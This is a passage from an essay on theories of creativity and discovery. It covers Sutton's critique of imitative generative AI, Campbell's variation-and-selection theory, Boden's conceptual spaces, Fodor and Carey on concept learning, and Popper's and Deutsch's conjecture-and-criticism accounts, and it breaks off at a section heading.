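The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on using rewards to train programs, applied a similar theory to AI in a 2026 speech called "AI Creativity and Discovery". He divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, so testing a variant and keeping it are separate steps. He says evolution, the scientific method and planning all follow this pattern.

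The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports Sutton's argument against generative AI that learns only to produce outputs resembling its examples. When such a system's output is good, the quality usually comes from the examples. The system can also produce something new, partly at random, but it cannot evaluate which of its new outputs are good. Sutton recalls a researchers' joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. Without evaluation, he says, a valuable novelty appears and is lost again. The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several generated images, or from a definite goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs correctly. Sutton does not object to imitation in a summary, where inventing things would be a fault.

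He exempts several systems, which he credits with true creativity and discovery: AlphaGo, which played a startling move in Go; AlphaZero, known for its unusual chess; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems; Claude Code, which writes software; and GT-Sophy, which drives in simulated races.

The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of the argument but objects that these exemptions undercut his verdict on language models. Claude Code is built on a language model, which can run the code it writes and revise it when a test fails. Sutton's argument therefore applies to imitation without a test, whatever the type of model. AlphaFold is also an awkward exemption because it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

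Other critics pointed out that developers no longer stop at imitation but also train language models with rewards for answers that a program can check. This training already involves variation, evaluation and retention. Sutton's defenders reply that it mostly teaches a model to choose better among answers it could already have given. Even if they are right, a system that reliably picks out a rare good answer has the evaluation that Sutton said was missing. It is harder to say how far the method extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test, and The Decoder also leaves this open. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no comparable routine for checking whether an explanation of a new disease is right.

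### Are a thinker's trials really blind?

The oldest complaint against Campbell's theory is that thinkers know what they are looking for. A chemist's ideas about a reaction depend on the problem and on what she knows about chemistry, whereas a mutation does not become more likely because an animal needs it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, the computer scientist Subrata Dasgupta and the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner have all criticised the theory along these lines. Sternberg compared the theory to a conventional religious faith.

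Kronfeldner's version is the most exact. She starts from the biologists' idea that a mutation is undirected if its usefulness doesn't affect how likely it is to occur. Direction can be strong or weak, but the absence of direction has no degrees, so an idea that is guided at all is not blind. Simonton answers that even literal blindness has degrees, since someone with 20/200 vision counts as legally blind and someone with 20/150 vision sees a little better. He adds that the theory never depended on an analogy with mutation. On his measures, an idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so it can be both guided and blind.

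Simonton's reply makes the theory much milder. If a half-informed guess counts as half blind, the claim that creative thinkers generate ideas blindly means only that they don't fully know which of their ideas will work. Sternberg, Dasgupta and Kronfeldner could accept that.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, offer a better defence. They first argue that some guidance is an illusion, using an example from Dennett. A con man writes to, say, 1,024 gamblers, telling half that a team will win next week and the other half that it will lose. He then writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them again. After five rounds, 32 people have seen him be right every time, and they may well think he can foresee the future. A scientist can give the same impression if her failed guesses were unconscious or forgotten, or if she hit on a theory by luck and thought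 of reasons for it afterwards.

Stein and Lipton admit that this explanation is incomplete. Astronomers reliably make conjectures about relevant things, such as asteroids, and it is very implausible that Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by concealed chance alone. They compare the problem to the evolution of wings, which are too complex to appear in a single mutation. Half a wing is no use for flying, but it may have helped its owner to trap insects, so natural selection could keep it until further changes made flight possible. In thinking, the equivalent of the half-wing is a heuristic, a rule or habit that narrows the search. For example, a chemist might look first at how similar compounds behave because doing so worked on earlier problems. Stein and Lipton argue that most such heuristics are left over from earlier and blinder trials, though some may be innate.

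On this defence, the chemist's present guesses are guided, but the guidance came from inheritance or from people's past successes and failures. The defence would fail only if some guidance had another source, and critics have not produced a clear example. But a heuristic that worked on old problems can mislead on a new one, so the defence does not explain how people guess well beyond their experience.

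### Sketches that change the standard

The psychologist Liane Gabora objects to the selection half of the theory. In biology, selection works on the members of a generation, which live at the same time and face the same environment. Gabora (2013) argues that an artist's sketches differ because making one changes the standards by which the artist judges the next. On her view, we cannot treat Picasso's successive sketches for *Guernica* as rivals from which he selected a winner.

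Simonton's theory allows trials to come one after another, as when an animal learns from rewards. He also grants that "variations" is only an approximate term, since a new idea may share nothing with earlier ones, for example after the thinker has reframed the problem. Campbell required selection to be consistent, and neither point fully answers Gabora's objection that it isn't. Simonton's evidence that Picasso sometimes returned to ideas he had put aside doesn't settle the matter either. An artist may go back to a discarded sketch because later ones have changed what he wants.

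Gabora's objection is weaker for explanations than for paintings. The damp patch appears on cold mornings and dries by noon whatever the owner thinks, so she has a steadier test than Picasso had. The owner's problem can still change as she works, and with it the kind of answer she looks for. Once she has ruled out the roof, she stops asking where water is getting in and starts asking where it could be forming.

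### Where good candidates come from

The physicist Michael Faraday said that even in the most successful cases, fewer than a tenth of an investigator's suggestions and hopes come to anything. Jevons thought that hardly a hundredth of a great discoverer's notions leave any record. Simonton quotes both men to show how wasteful creative thinking is. But a success rate near one in a hundred would be astonishing if usefulness had no influence on which ideas occurred to people. A chemist could write down hypotheses about a single reaction for the rest of her life, and almost all of them would be hopeless. The ideas Faraday discarded must already have been far better than most of those hypotheses.

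Campbell would credit the improvement to his vicarious selectors, which can explain much of it, such as why no modern chemist considers phlogiston, the substance that people once thought escaped from burning things. But a selector can only reject or pass an idea that somebody has already formed. Simonton does not attribute the forming of ideas to any single process. He lists nineteen processes or groups of processes that can supply blind variations, including Koestler's bisociation, Mednick's remote association, daydreaming and systematic search, and says that each works only some of the time. He regards this generality as an advantage and thinks that appealing to a special creative process would beg the question.

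In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell describe variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to cases of fit. That seems right, but it also limits what the theory can explain. Campbell explains why the ideas people keep tend to fit whatever test they use, and he shows that no one can be certain in advance that a new idea will succeed. He does not explain why one person thinks of the right idea while another with the same knowledge and standards never does.

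Defenders can reply that Darwin did not know why offspring vary either, yet natural selection still explained adaptation. His explanation worked without that knowledge because it relied on small inherited differences, huge numbers of organisms and millions of years. A scientist may consider a few dozen serious ideas in a career, and one of them may differ greatly from anything before it, so the source of the ideas matters much more. Deutsch likewise sees a basic difference between mutations and conjectures, which people make to solve a problem.

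## The case that creativity changes the rules for forming ideas

Campbell did not explain why an idea occurs to one thinker and not to another with the same knowledge. Margaret Boden suggests that the second thinker may be following rules that exclude the idea. If everyone in a field assumes that ideas must have a certain form, searching harder among the permitted ideas will never produce one that lacks it, so somebody has to change the rules first.

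### Exploring a space and changing it

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists did this when they drew Ken Livingstone, a London mayor known for loving newts, with a newt's crest and tail. Exploratory and transformational creativity both involve a conceptual space, which has its own elements and rules. Boden thinks of these spaces as styles of thinking that people pick up from their culture, such as the sonnet, the fugue or a branch of chemistry.

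Someone who explores a conceptual space follows its rules and finds an idea those rules already allowed. Boden compares this to driving with a road map. A driver who turns off the motorway may discover a village she had never noticed, though it was already on the map. Transformation is more like re-routing the motorway, which a driver can't do. A thinker can sometimes change a style of thinking so that a formerly impossible idea becomes possible.

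In the online magazine IAI, Boden explains that people often change a rule after testing a style and finding that it cannot give them what they want. Classical portraits showed a face from a single viewpoint, so a face in profile could have only one eye. The cubists dropped that convention, and in *The Weeping Woman* (1937) Picasso put both eyes on the same side of the face. In *Précis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) calls combinational creativity "improbabilist". She calls the deeper kind "impossibilist" because it produces ideas that nobody could have formed under the old rules.

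Boden doesn't think this happens often. According to du Sautoy, in *The Types of Creativity*, she believes exploration accounts for 97 per cent of human creativity. A University of Sussex lecture slide, *Difficulties with Boden's distinction*, points out that she never meant transformation as a definition of creativity, though readers often take it as one.

### Geometry without Euclid's parallels

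Euclid derived the theorems of geometry from a few assumptions, including one about parallel lines. Its usual modern form is that through any point not on a given straight line, you can draw exactly one line that never meets the first. Mathematicians believed this for about two thousand years, but it seemed less obvious than Euclid's other assumptions, and many tried to prove it from the rest.

In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by contradiction. He assumed the postulate was false and worked out what would follow. He found many odd results, such as that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, but no contradiction. He rejected the assumption anyway, saying it was repugnant to the nature of the straight line.

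About a century later, Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary independently made the same assumption and accepted the results as a geometry in its own right. In this geometry, many lines through the point never meet the first line. The larger a triangle's area, the further its angles fall short of 180 degrees, so a scale model never has exactly the same angles as the original. Eugenio Beltrami later showed how to represent the new geometry within Euclid's, so it could contain a contradiction only if Euclid's did too.

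Boden's favourite example is August Kekulé's proposal in 1865 that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Until then, chemists had pictured carbon atoms as joined in chains. Kekulé's proposal opened up the chemistry of a family of compounds. In music, composers had long written pieces around a home note to which the harmony returns, and in the early twentieth century Arnold Schoenberg began to write without one.

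### Could the old rules have produced it?

Under Boden's test, an idea is radically creative if the old rules could not have generated it. Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, quotes her requirement that "one must identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible". A new sonnet fails the test however good it is, because the rules for sonnets already allowed it. Lobachevsky's geometry passes because the angles of its triangles don't add up to 180 degrees, which is logically impossible under Euclid's assumptions. The test avoids the triviality objection to recombination because anyone who applies it has to name the rules.

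Saccheri's work makes the test harder to apply. A proof by contradiction lets you assume whatever you like, so he could derive much of the new geometry without breaking any of the old rules. He could state the theorems as consequences of a supposition, but the rules did not allow him to assert them. The test therefore has to be about what a thinker may put forward as a serious possibility, not merely what she can state. Even with that change, Saccheri and Lobachevsky had formed largely the same idea, and Lobachevsky's advance was to judge it differently.

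Dartnall's own objection is that many creative things have no elements for rules to combine. A potter who shapes a lump of clay is not assembling parts, and an artist who draws a face does not retrieve a stored cheekbone curve and attach it. *Hamlet* does consist of words, but English grammar doesn't explain why the play is original. Boden replied that plots are complex structures that call for exploration and transformation. Her reply is fair, but it doesn't specify the elements and rules of the space of plots. Her test works best for geometry, chess and harmony, where people have written the rules down.

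### Wiggins's formal version

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make Boden's account exact. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, uses four components:

- *U* is the universe of all possible concepts.
- *R* is a set of rules that determines which members of *U* belong to the conceptual space. Call that space *C*.
- *T* is the set of rules that a particular thinker uses to move from one concept to another.
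- *E* is a set of rules for judging how valuable a concept is.

Wiggins criticises Boden for not distinguishing *R* from *T*. An expert organist can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginner struggles to do it at all. Both accept the same rules of harmony, so they share *R*, but the organist has a much better *T*.

A good idea can therefore be out of reach for two reasons. It may lie in a part of *C* that the thinker's *T* never leads to, in which case she needs a new technique, or it may lie outside *C*, in which case somebody has to change *R*. Kekulé's ring could be an example of either. If chemists had a rule against rings, he changed *R*, but if they had never thought of joining the ends of a chain, he changed only how he searched. Boden says that the chemistry of the time excluded rings, while Dartnall says he doesn't know enough of the history to judge.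 Wiggins points out that *E* stayed the same either way, because chemists judged the ring by whether it explained the chemical data.

This version also casts doubt on Boden's view that transformation is the deepest kind of creativity. A change to *R* might add only one dull concept to *C*, while someone exploring *C* without changing *R* might find something extraordinary. Du Sautoy describes how mathematicians started from four simple axioms for groups of symmetries and spent 150 years listing all the basic kinds. One of these, the Monster, has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms, yet it was within the original rules.

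### Transformation as exploration one level up

The AI researcher Alan Bundy argued that changing the rules is itself a kind of exploration in a comment on Boden's National Humanities Center essay, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* He used the example of rugby. Players and coaches look for new tactics within the rules. The sport's governing board keeps revising the rules to make the game safer or more exciting, so it is exploring possible rulebooks.

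Wiggins makes the same argument formally. *R* and *T* are both written in some language, so every possible version of them is a set of strings in that language. These possible sets of rules form a new universe, which a thinker can search using rules about rules. A new *R* is worth having if it lets in concepts that score highly under the old *E*. Transforming one space is therefore the same as exploring another space one level up.

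Boden agreed with Bundy that the line between exploration and transformation isn't sharp. One could treat tonal harmony from the Renaissance to Schoenberg as a single space, or say that composers had already entered a new one when they began to change key within a melody. She also suggested some rules for changing other rules that might work in almost any field, such as considering the negative or dropping a constraint.

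The argument doesn't remove the distinction altogether, because a triangle with angles adding up to 170 degrees is outside Euclid's geometry however anyone came to think of it. But it makes a special mental process of transformation unnecessary, which weakens Boden's account of where unusual ideas come from. Dropping a constraint is easy. Lobachevsky could have dropped any of Euclid's assumptions, or added a silly one, so he still had to choose among a great many possible changes, most of them worthless, just as Poincaré had to choose among combinations. Boden makes a similar point about computers in her IAI article, noting that some programs already alter their own rules at random and that the key problem is to tell which results are valuable.

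Wiggins thinks that one real difference remains. He argues that to transform a space, a thinker has to be aware in some sense of the rules she is following, and he treats happy accidents separately. This fits Lobachevsky, who knew which assumption he was denying, but it seems too strict as a general requirement. Wiggins himself describes cases, which he calls aberration, in which a thinker's technique leads her outside the accepted space even though she didn't plan to change it. If other people value the result, they may revise *R* to include it. For example, a composer who breaks a rule by mistake and likes the sound can change music as much as if she had broken it on purpose.

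Changing the rules also doesn't distinguish new explanations from other new ideas. Schoenberg changed the rules of harmony without explaining anything. The plumber who blamed the damp patch on a cracked pipe offered a different explanation but didn't change any rule about what can cause damp.

### Can anyone learn a new concept?

Lobachevsky could state his geometry in the old vocabulary of points, lines and angles. Other ideas seem to need concepts that nobody has yet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn such a concept.

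*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates Fodor's argument with a common type of experiment. The subject sees shapes of various sizes and colours and must work out which of them are "daxes". Suppose that a dax is anything small or red. She first guesses that daxes are small things, then sees a large red one, and eventually settles on "small or red". Psychologists would say that she has learned a new concept. Fodor would say that she must already have been able to think "small or red" to test it, and that she has learned only that "dax" means that.

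Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record Fodor's own summary of the argument at a symposium. His original version had three steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about it.
2. Nobody can learn the most basic concepts this way, because learners need them to state the hypotheses.
3. Most concepts are basic, meaning that they can't be defined in terms of others.

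It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. Many critics rejected the third step, so Fodor made a version of the argument without it, in which he claims that "you can't learn a concept you don't already have". Even if "bachelor" just means "unmarried man", a child who tests that hypothesis has to think about unmarried men, and a child who can do that already has the concept.

He did not conclude that all concepts are innate, because he thought people might acquire some without learning them, as a duckling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. If he is right, nobody can reason their way to concepts beyond those they already have, and every apparent change of rules is a move to another part of a larger space.

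### How children get to seven

The psychologist Susan Carey agrees that learners can't test a hypothesis they have no means of stating, but she argues that they can acquire the means. Her clearest example, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), is how children learn what number words mean.

Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects. They can also estimate larger numbers, but too roughly to tell ten from eleven. Young children also distinguish singular from plural, which helps them learn language. None of these abilities lets a child think of exactly seven things.

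Soon after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they might recite "a, b, c, d". Carey calls the list a placeholder because the words have an order but no other meaning yet. Next they learn what "one" means, while taking all the other number words to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and then "three" and "four". A child who has learned only "one" and "two" may be able to count aloud to ten, but she can't hand over five crayons when asked.

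Eventually the child notices that the number words she understands are also the first words of the list. She sees that moving one word along the list goes with adding one more thing to the group, and guesses that this holds for the rest of the list. "Seven" then means one more than "six", and she can use it to think about a number that neither of her infant systems could represent. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. Tests support Carey's claim that children lack the concept beforehand, because a child who knows only "one" and "two" on one task also knows only those two on quite different tasks.

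Fodor could reply that to guess that the next word means one more, the child must already be able to think "the next word means one more", so she had the necessary concepts all along. But on Carey's account, the child could not have made this guess with either infant system alone, because one stops at three or four and the other can't represent *exactly* one more. She also needed the list. Carey herself says the new system gets its power from "combining distinct representational resources", so a defender of the recombination account can reasonably count this as recombination. It would not fit Hume's version, though, because the child doesn't build "seven" by combining ideas she already had as an infant.

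*On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) tries to answer two further objections from the philosopher Georges Rey. Rey says that a person possesses a concept if she has the potential to use it, so bootstrapping only brings out concepts the child already had. Carey replies that in this sense everyone possesses "quark" at birth, which doesn't explain how anyone comes to think about quarks. Rey also says that Carey ignores a well-known puzzle about induction. The first four number words fit other rules equally well, such as one on which the numbers start again after ten. Carey answers that she is explaining how the child comes to guess the rule, not what would justify the guess. That seems right, but it leaves open why children guess this rule rather than another.

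### From heaviness to density

Carey's example of weight and density is closer to scientific discovery. Many children have a single concept of heaviness that mixes the two. They say that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. They also can't find a rule for which things float, because floating depends on density and they have no separate concept of it.

Carey describes a course of lessons that the researcher Carol Smith designed to separate the two concepts. Pupils who think that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why fifty grains weigh something. They also work with drawings of dots in equal-sized boxes. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots in each box for density. Twelve dots in three boxes give four dots per box, and the same twelve dots in two boxes give six. The formula D = W/V (density equals weight divided by volume)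 starts out as another placeholder, because the pupils have only one concept of heaviness for both *D* and *W*. By moving back and forth between the drawings and real objects, they gradually give each letter its own meaning and can then work out why some things float.

Carey thinks scientists do something similar, though they have to invent their placeholders, whereas children get theirs from adults. Kepler, for example, coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun gave out that moved the planets, then used analogies with light and magnetism to work out what it might be like.

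Rule and Piantadosi think Fodor may be right in principle, but that this matters little in practice. Python could express every possible Python program on the day it was released, but people still had to write the programs. Human thought may likewise be unable, in theory, to gain expressive power. In practice, though, people have limited time and memory, so building a useful concept lets them think about things that were previously beyond them.

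The philosopher Michael Deigan offers a reply to Fodor that would suit Campbell. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) argues that Fodor assumes people can only do what they already have the ability to do. A beginner at darts can hit the bullseye by luck without having that ability. If the mind generates some of its hypotheses by random sampling, as many cognitive scientists think, a learner might likewise arrive by chance at a concept she did not already have and then test it.

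Together, these replies leave Fodor's argument with little force as an objection to new ideas. He may have shown that every concept a person acquires was in some sense available from the start, as every English novel was once there was an alphabet. But Kepler and the children still had to find out which of the available concepts to form.

### Is creativity a kind of experience?

The philosopher Bence Nanay thinks that neither recombination nor a change of rules covers every case, and he doubts that creativity has any single distinctive mechanism. He compares it to happiness or being in love, which probably have no single mechanism either. According to Nanay, creative processes have in common how people experience them. A process is creative if the thinker experiences the resulting idea as something she had not taken to be possible before. She must be right about that, and the idea must not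 feel like something she learned from someone else.

Suppose a pupil has to find a whole number between 1 and 999 that solves a problem. She could try them all in turn, or suddenly see a way to work out the answer. Nanay counts only the second method as creative, even if everyone else in the class has already thought of it. His account also explains why good ideas often seem to happen to us, since a moment earlier we had not considered them possible. It explains, too, why hearing a friend's clever solution can feel like finding one yourself.

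Poincaré's discovery fits the account well, since he found functions that he had been trying to prove impossible. James Watson's fits less easily. He already regarded the correct arrangement of DNA's bases as one of four possibilities, so Nanay would have to say that settling on it was not creative, and that any creative part came earlier or lay in seeing why it worked. Nanay also discusses Billy, a slow pupil who solves a problem long after the rest of the class. Billy experiences the solution as a new possibility, but few people would call him creative. Nanay admits this and replies that the experience is necessary for creativity but may not be sufficient.

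A more serious problem is that Nanay's examples seem to depend on more than experience. The pupil who tries every number feels no surprise because the answer was on her list from the start, whereas the pupil who sees a shortcut has thought of something that was not on any list. Their different feelings are a sign that they reached the answer in different ways. Nanay also requires the thinker to be right about the novelty, and whether she is right depends on which possibilities she had considered before, not on how the idea feels. He may still be right that many different mechanisms can produce such an idea.

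Nanay concludes that a computer can be creative only if it has experiences, though he allows that one without them might still produce something original. He also accepts that his account offers no method for being creative. The account also doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, since the inventor of a perpetual motion machine may be just as surprised by his idea as Kekulé was by the benzene ring.

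## Deutsch's case that creativity is conjecture and criticism aimed at explanation

Popper thought that knowledge grows through guessing and criticism. Guessing is necessary because, he thought, nobody can extract a theory from observations. Criticism then tests the guesses. A perpetual motion machine fails as soon as someone works out where its energy would have to come from. Kekulé's ring model of benzene survived its critics, though he had to amend it. Deutsch accepts Popper's account and adds that the guesses are aimed at explanation.

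### Why observations don't supply theories

Popper once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling the physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In *Science*, Popper (1957) uses the story to argue that nobody can observe without some question or interest that picks out what matters.

Popper agreed with Hume that no number of past cases proves anything about the next one, but he rejected Hume's view that people come to believe in regularities because events repeat. No two events are exactly alike, so an event counts as a repetition only for someone who already treats it as similar to an earlier one. Popper cites a report about some puppies that sniffed once at a lighted cigarette and fled. A few days later they bounded away, sneezing, from a rolled piece of white paper. After a single experience, the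 puppies had grouped the paper with the cigarette. If Hume explained this by earlier repetitions, he would have to explain how the puppies had recognised those, and so on without end. Popper concluded that expectations come before repetitions. The earliest are inborn, such as a baby's expectation that someone will feed it, and they can be wrong.

Popper argued that a machine could not learn rules from repetition alone. He had no doubt that engineers could build a machine that found the rules in sequences of coloured counters. But the engineers would have to decide beforehand which counters were alike and what sorts of rule the machine could look for, so they would already have solved the problem of similarity.

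These arguments show that a learner needs assumptions before she can learn from observation, but not that observations only test guesses and never suggest them. The owner of the damp ceiling thinks of cold surfaces because the patch appears on cold mornings. Popper can accept this, since he grants that observations come before any particular hypothesis and create the need for it. But calling her idea a "guess" understates how much her observations constrain it.

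### From one problem to the next

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, summarises the growth of knowledge in a short formula:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is error elimination, and P2 is the new problem that results. For the owner, P1 is why the patch appears on cold mornings whether or not it has rained. Her tentative theory is that moisture from the shower condenses on the pipe. To look for errors in it, she asks her family to shower at the gym for a week. If the patch appears anyway, P2 is finding another source of moisture.

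Popper advises proposing several rival theories, if possible, and comparing them chiefly by how well they solve P1. He also considers how far P2 is from P1, because the best theories lead to deep and unexpected new problems. If the owner blamed a ghost for wetting the ceiling, she would have to ask why the ghost came only on cold mornings, which is her original problem again.

Campbell's theory and Popper's cycle both alternate trial and elimination, and both describe how good candidates survive a test, but Popper's cycle also describes how the question changes.

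Popper argues that nobody can scientifically predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could work out next year's theory today would already have discovered it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive future theories from a list of present ideas, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that next year's theory, once we have it, will turn out to consist of old parts.

### Explanation as the aim

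In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) compares a scientific problem to a conjuring trick. Someone who has seen many shows can predict that the person sawn in half will reappear unharmed, without knowing how the trick is done. Such predictions are of limited use. Only a spectator who knows how the conjurer makes balls disappear from under cups can tell whether the trick would also work with lighted candles.

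Deutsch defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. The trick of sawing a person in half puzzles adults because they know what saws do to people, and it may bore a small child who doesn't. People wondered what stars are because they believed that unsupported things fall and that lights run out of fuel, yet the stars seemed to stay up and shine forever. A solution is an explanation that doesn't contain the conflict. In this case, stars turned out to fall and to need fuel after all.

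In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of an earlier book, Deutsch distinguishes understanding from knowing many facts. Nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, but many astrophysicists understand the planets' motions as well as anyone currently can, because they know the theory that covers them.

*My colleague*, a blog post about Deutsch's work, objects that people often build things before they can explain them. Deutsch holds that people first discovered good explanatory theories of flight and then flew. The blogger points out that an inventor might see birds turn by changing the angle of their wings, and copy them. The blogger suggests fitting such cases into Deutsch's account by counting very practical ideas as explanations, and perhaps even trial and error as conjecture and criticism.

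That last step concedes too much, because it would mean that a baker who only keeps the recipes that sell has explained something about bread. But the inventor does have a small explanation, that the angle of the wing causes the turn. This may be enough to steer a glider but not to design a better wing. Deutsch can still claim that explanations guide invention if he allows them to be this modest.

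### Why the word "just" is false

Deutsch's remarks about recombination seem to conflict. In his chapter on explanations, he accepts that people make theories, like new conjuring tricks, by combining and altering existing ideas to improve them. But when Naval asked him to help refute the recombination view, he argued against it at length, though he objected only to the word "just" in the claim that creativity is just recombination.

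Deutsch compared the view that new ideas are just recombinations of old ones to the claim that humans are just atoms. People contain nothing besides atoms, but it doesn't follow that a list of atoms tells you what people are. He then contrasted Manhattan a thousand years ago with Manhattan today. No natural process would have produced a skyscraper, so an explanation of the change has to mention creativity. Yet if you examined an architect at work under a microscope, you would find only atoms or, at another level, old ideas combining. Deutsch argued that if all ideas were just recombinations, the skyscraper would contain nothing that wasn't already there when our ancestors were banging rocks together, but they couldn't build skyscrapers and we can.

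A defender of recombination can easily answer that the parts were old but the arrangement was new. In a related reply to Deutsch, Naval said that people went from banging rocks to shaping them into tools, then combined what they knew about tools with what they knew about digging, and so on.

Deutsch answered that even evolution isn't just recombination, because it involves selection as well as variation. He thinks it absurd to say that the design of a pterodactyl was already in the DNA of its flightless ancestors. The ability to fly didn't exist in that lineage until it evolved. (He called these ancestors dinosaurs. Pterodactyls were relatives of dinosaurs, not their descendants, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

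Deutsch's case is clearer with the pterodactyl than with the skyscraper. The pterodactyl's DNA consisted of the same four bases as its ancestors' DNA, so the bases can't explain why it had wings. It had wings because some variants helped the animals that carried them to survive and breed. Similarly, skyscrapers exist because people wanted tall buildings, worked out why some designs would fall down, and changed them. Deutsch's two statements are therefore compatible, since in the chapter he describes what people make theories from and what they are trying to do, and in the interview he denies that the materials alone explain the result.

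In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that Einstein created the knowledge in general relativity "out of nothing". The phrase is misleading, because Einstein used earlier physics and a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had already developed. Deutsch explains that the theory had not been implicit anywhere before, whether in Einstein's brain or in the Big Bang. He seems to mean that earlier ideas didn't contain the theory, not that Einstein managed without them.

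### What thought adds to variation

If evolution can also produce something new, Deutsch has to say how thinking differs from it. One difference is that thinkers have their own problems. In Naval's interview, Deutsch describes a lecture, probably in the 1980s, about robots that learned to walk by a so-called evolutionary program. Some of them walked in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen, and the researchers called this creativity. Deutsch wondered what the robots would be doing in a year or two, and realised they would do nothing new unless the graduate student thought of it, because the problem of walking was the student's and not theirs.

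But people also work on problems they get from others. Deutsch says that the mathematician David Hilbert learned of Einstein's problem at a lecture, went home and wrote down the equations of general relativity without understanding them. The story leaves out months of work and is unfair to Hilbert, but even in this version he found the right equations by working on someone else's problem. A more plausible requirement is that a thinker understand the problem and be free to change or drop it, whoever raised it first.

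Thinkers can also criticise an idea before trying it out. Deutsch imagines an aeronautical engineer who wonders on the way to work whether wings should be made of paper, and who can answer the question without building the aeroplane. Campbell's vicarious selectors also eliminate bad ideas without a full trial, but an engineer who knows why paper wings would fail has learned something about what to try next. Natural selection produces no such explanation when it removes an animal that fails.

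Deutsch most emphasises that ideas can skip intermediate stages that wouldn't work. A species can evolve wings only if its members survive at every stage. By contrast, as he tells Naval, someone can suggest in one sentence that an aeroplane's tailplane should be a single object, and an engineer can then criticise the suggestion. Changing the old design into the new one by tiny steps would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that couldn't fly, but nobody has to build them.

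Goals can change during the search as well. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search completely. He contrasts it with computer chess, where programmers have made progress by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A person can decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or can invent a different game. Deutsch regards goals as ideas like any others, which people create and improve as they go. He also agrees with Popper that there is no general test of truth, so a thinker's standards are open to criticism too. Gabora observes that an artist's sketches change the standards for later ones, which is a problem for Campbell but is what Deutsch would expect.

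Deutsch tells Naval that if Mozart were alive, his next great work would be recognisably Mozart but also recognisably different, not a synthesis of his existing works. Deutsch would therefore like to write a program that guesses what Mozart was trying to do, instead of one that reproduces what his finished works have in common. Boden would say that Mozart might change the rules of his style. Deutsch's account adds that Mozart would change them because he had a problem the old rules couldn't solve.

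Deutsch offers this as one of his wild ideas, and nobody can check it against works Mozart never wrote. It is also hard to reconcile with his definition of creativity as the capacity to create new explanations, because a symphony doesn't explain anything. He could say that Mozart needed explanations of why some tunes work and others don't, even if he never put them into words. Otherwise, the example suggests that creativity aims to solve problems in general, and that explaining is only one kind of problem-solving.

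### Updating a list of hypotheses

On a popular view of rational thinking, people should adjust how strongly they believe each hypothesis by Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before we consider the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence would be overall.

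Deutsch objects that this procedure can't generate new guesses and can at most fine-tune existing ones or choose among them. He is discussing how people learn by imitation. Someone watches an elder cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling, and has to guess what these actions are for. If it never occurs to her that he wants to make a fire, updating won't give her the idea.

The ceiling example shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose the owner has thought of only two causes, a leaking roof (probability 0.8) and a leaking water tank (0.2). She then learns that rain makes no difference. She thinks this would be very unlikely if the roof leaked (0.05) and quite likely if the tank did (0.8). The overall probability of the evidence is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the probability of a leaking tank rises to 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. She has applied the rule correctly but become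 confident of the wrong answer, because she hadn't thought of the real cause, condensation.

A Bayesian could advise her to reserve some probability for "something else". This is sensible, but she can't calculate how likely the evidence would be under an explanation she hasn't thought of, and doing so wouldn't help her think of the pipe. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious solution, in which the list contains every hypothesis that a computer program could express. But no computer can do the full calculation, so any real thinker would still need a way to decide which hypotheses to consider.

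Many cognitive scientists accept that Bayes's rule doesn't propose hypotheses, so they combine it with a separate process that does, often partly at random. Deutsch's objection is correct about the rule, but to refute these combined theories he would also have to show that their way of proposing hypotheses couldn't produce a new explanation.

Deutsch's distinction between fine-tuning a theory and creating one is still useful. He points out to Naval that Newton's theory of gravity contained a constant whose value Newton didn't know. Henry Cavendish later devised an experiment to measure it. Deutsch says this took great creativity in designing the apparatus but none about gravity, because Newton's explanation was the same before and after the measurement.

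### People as universal explainers
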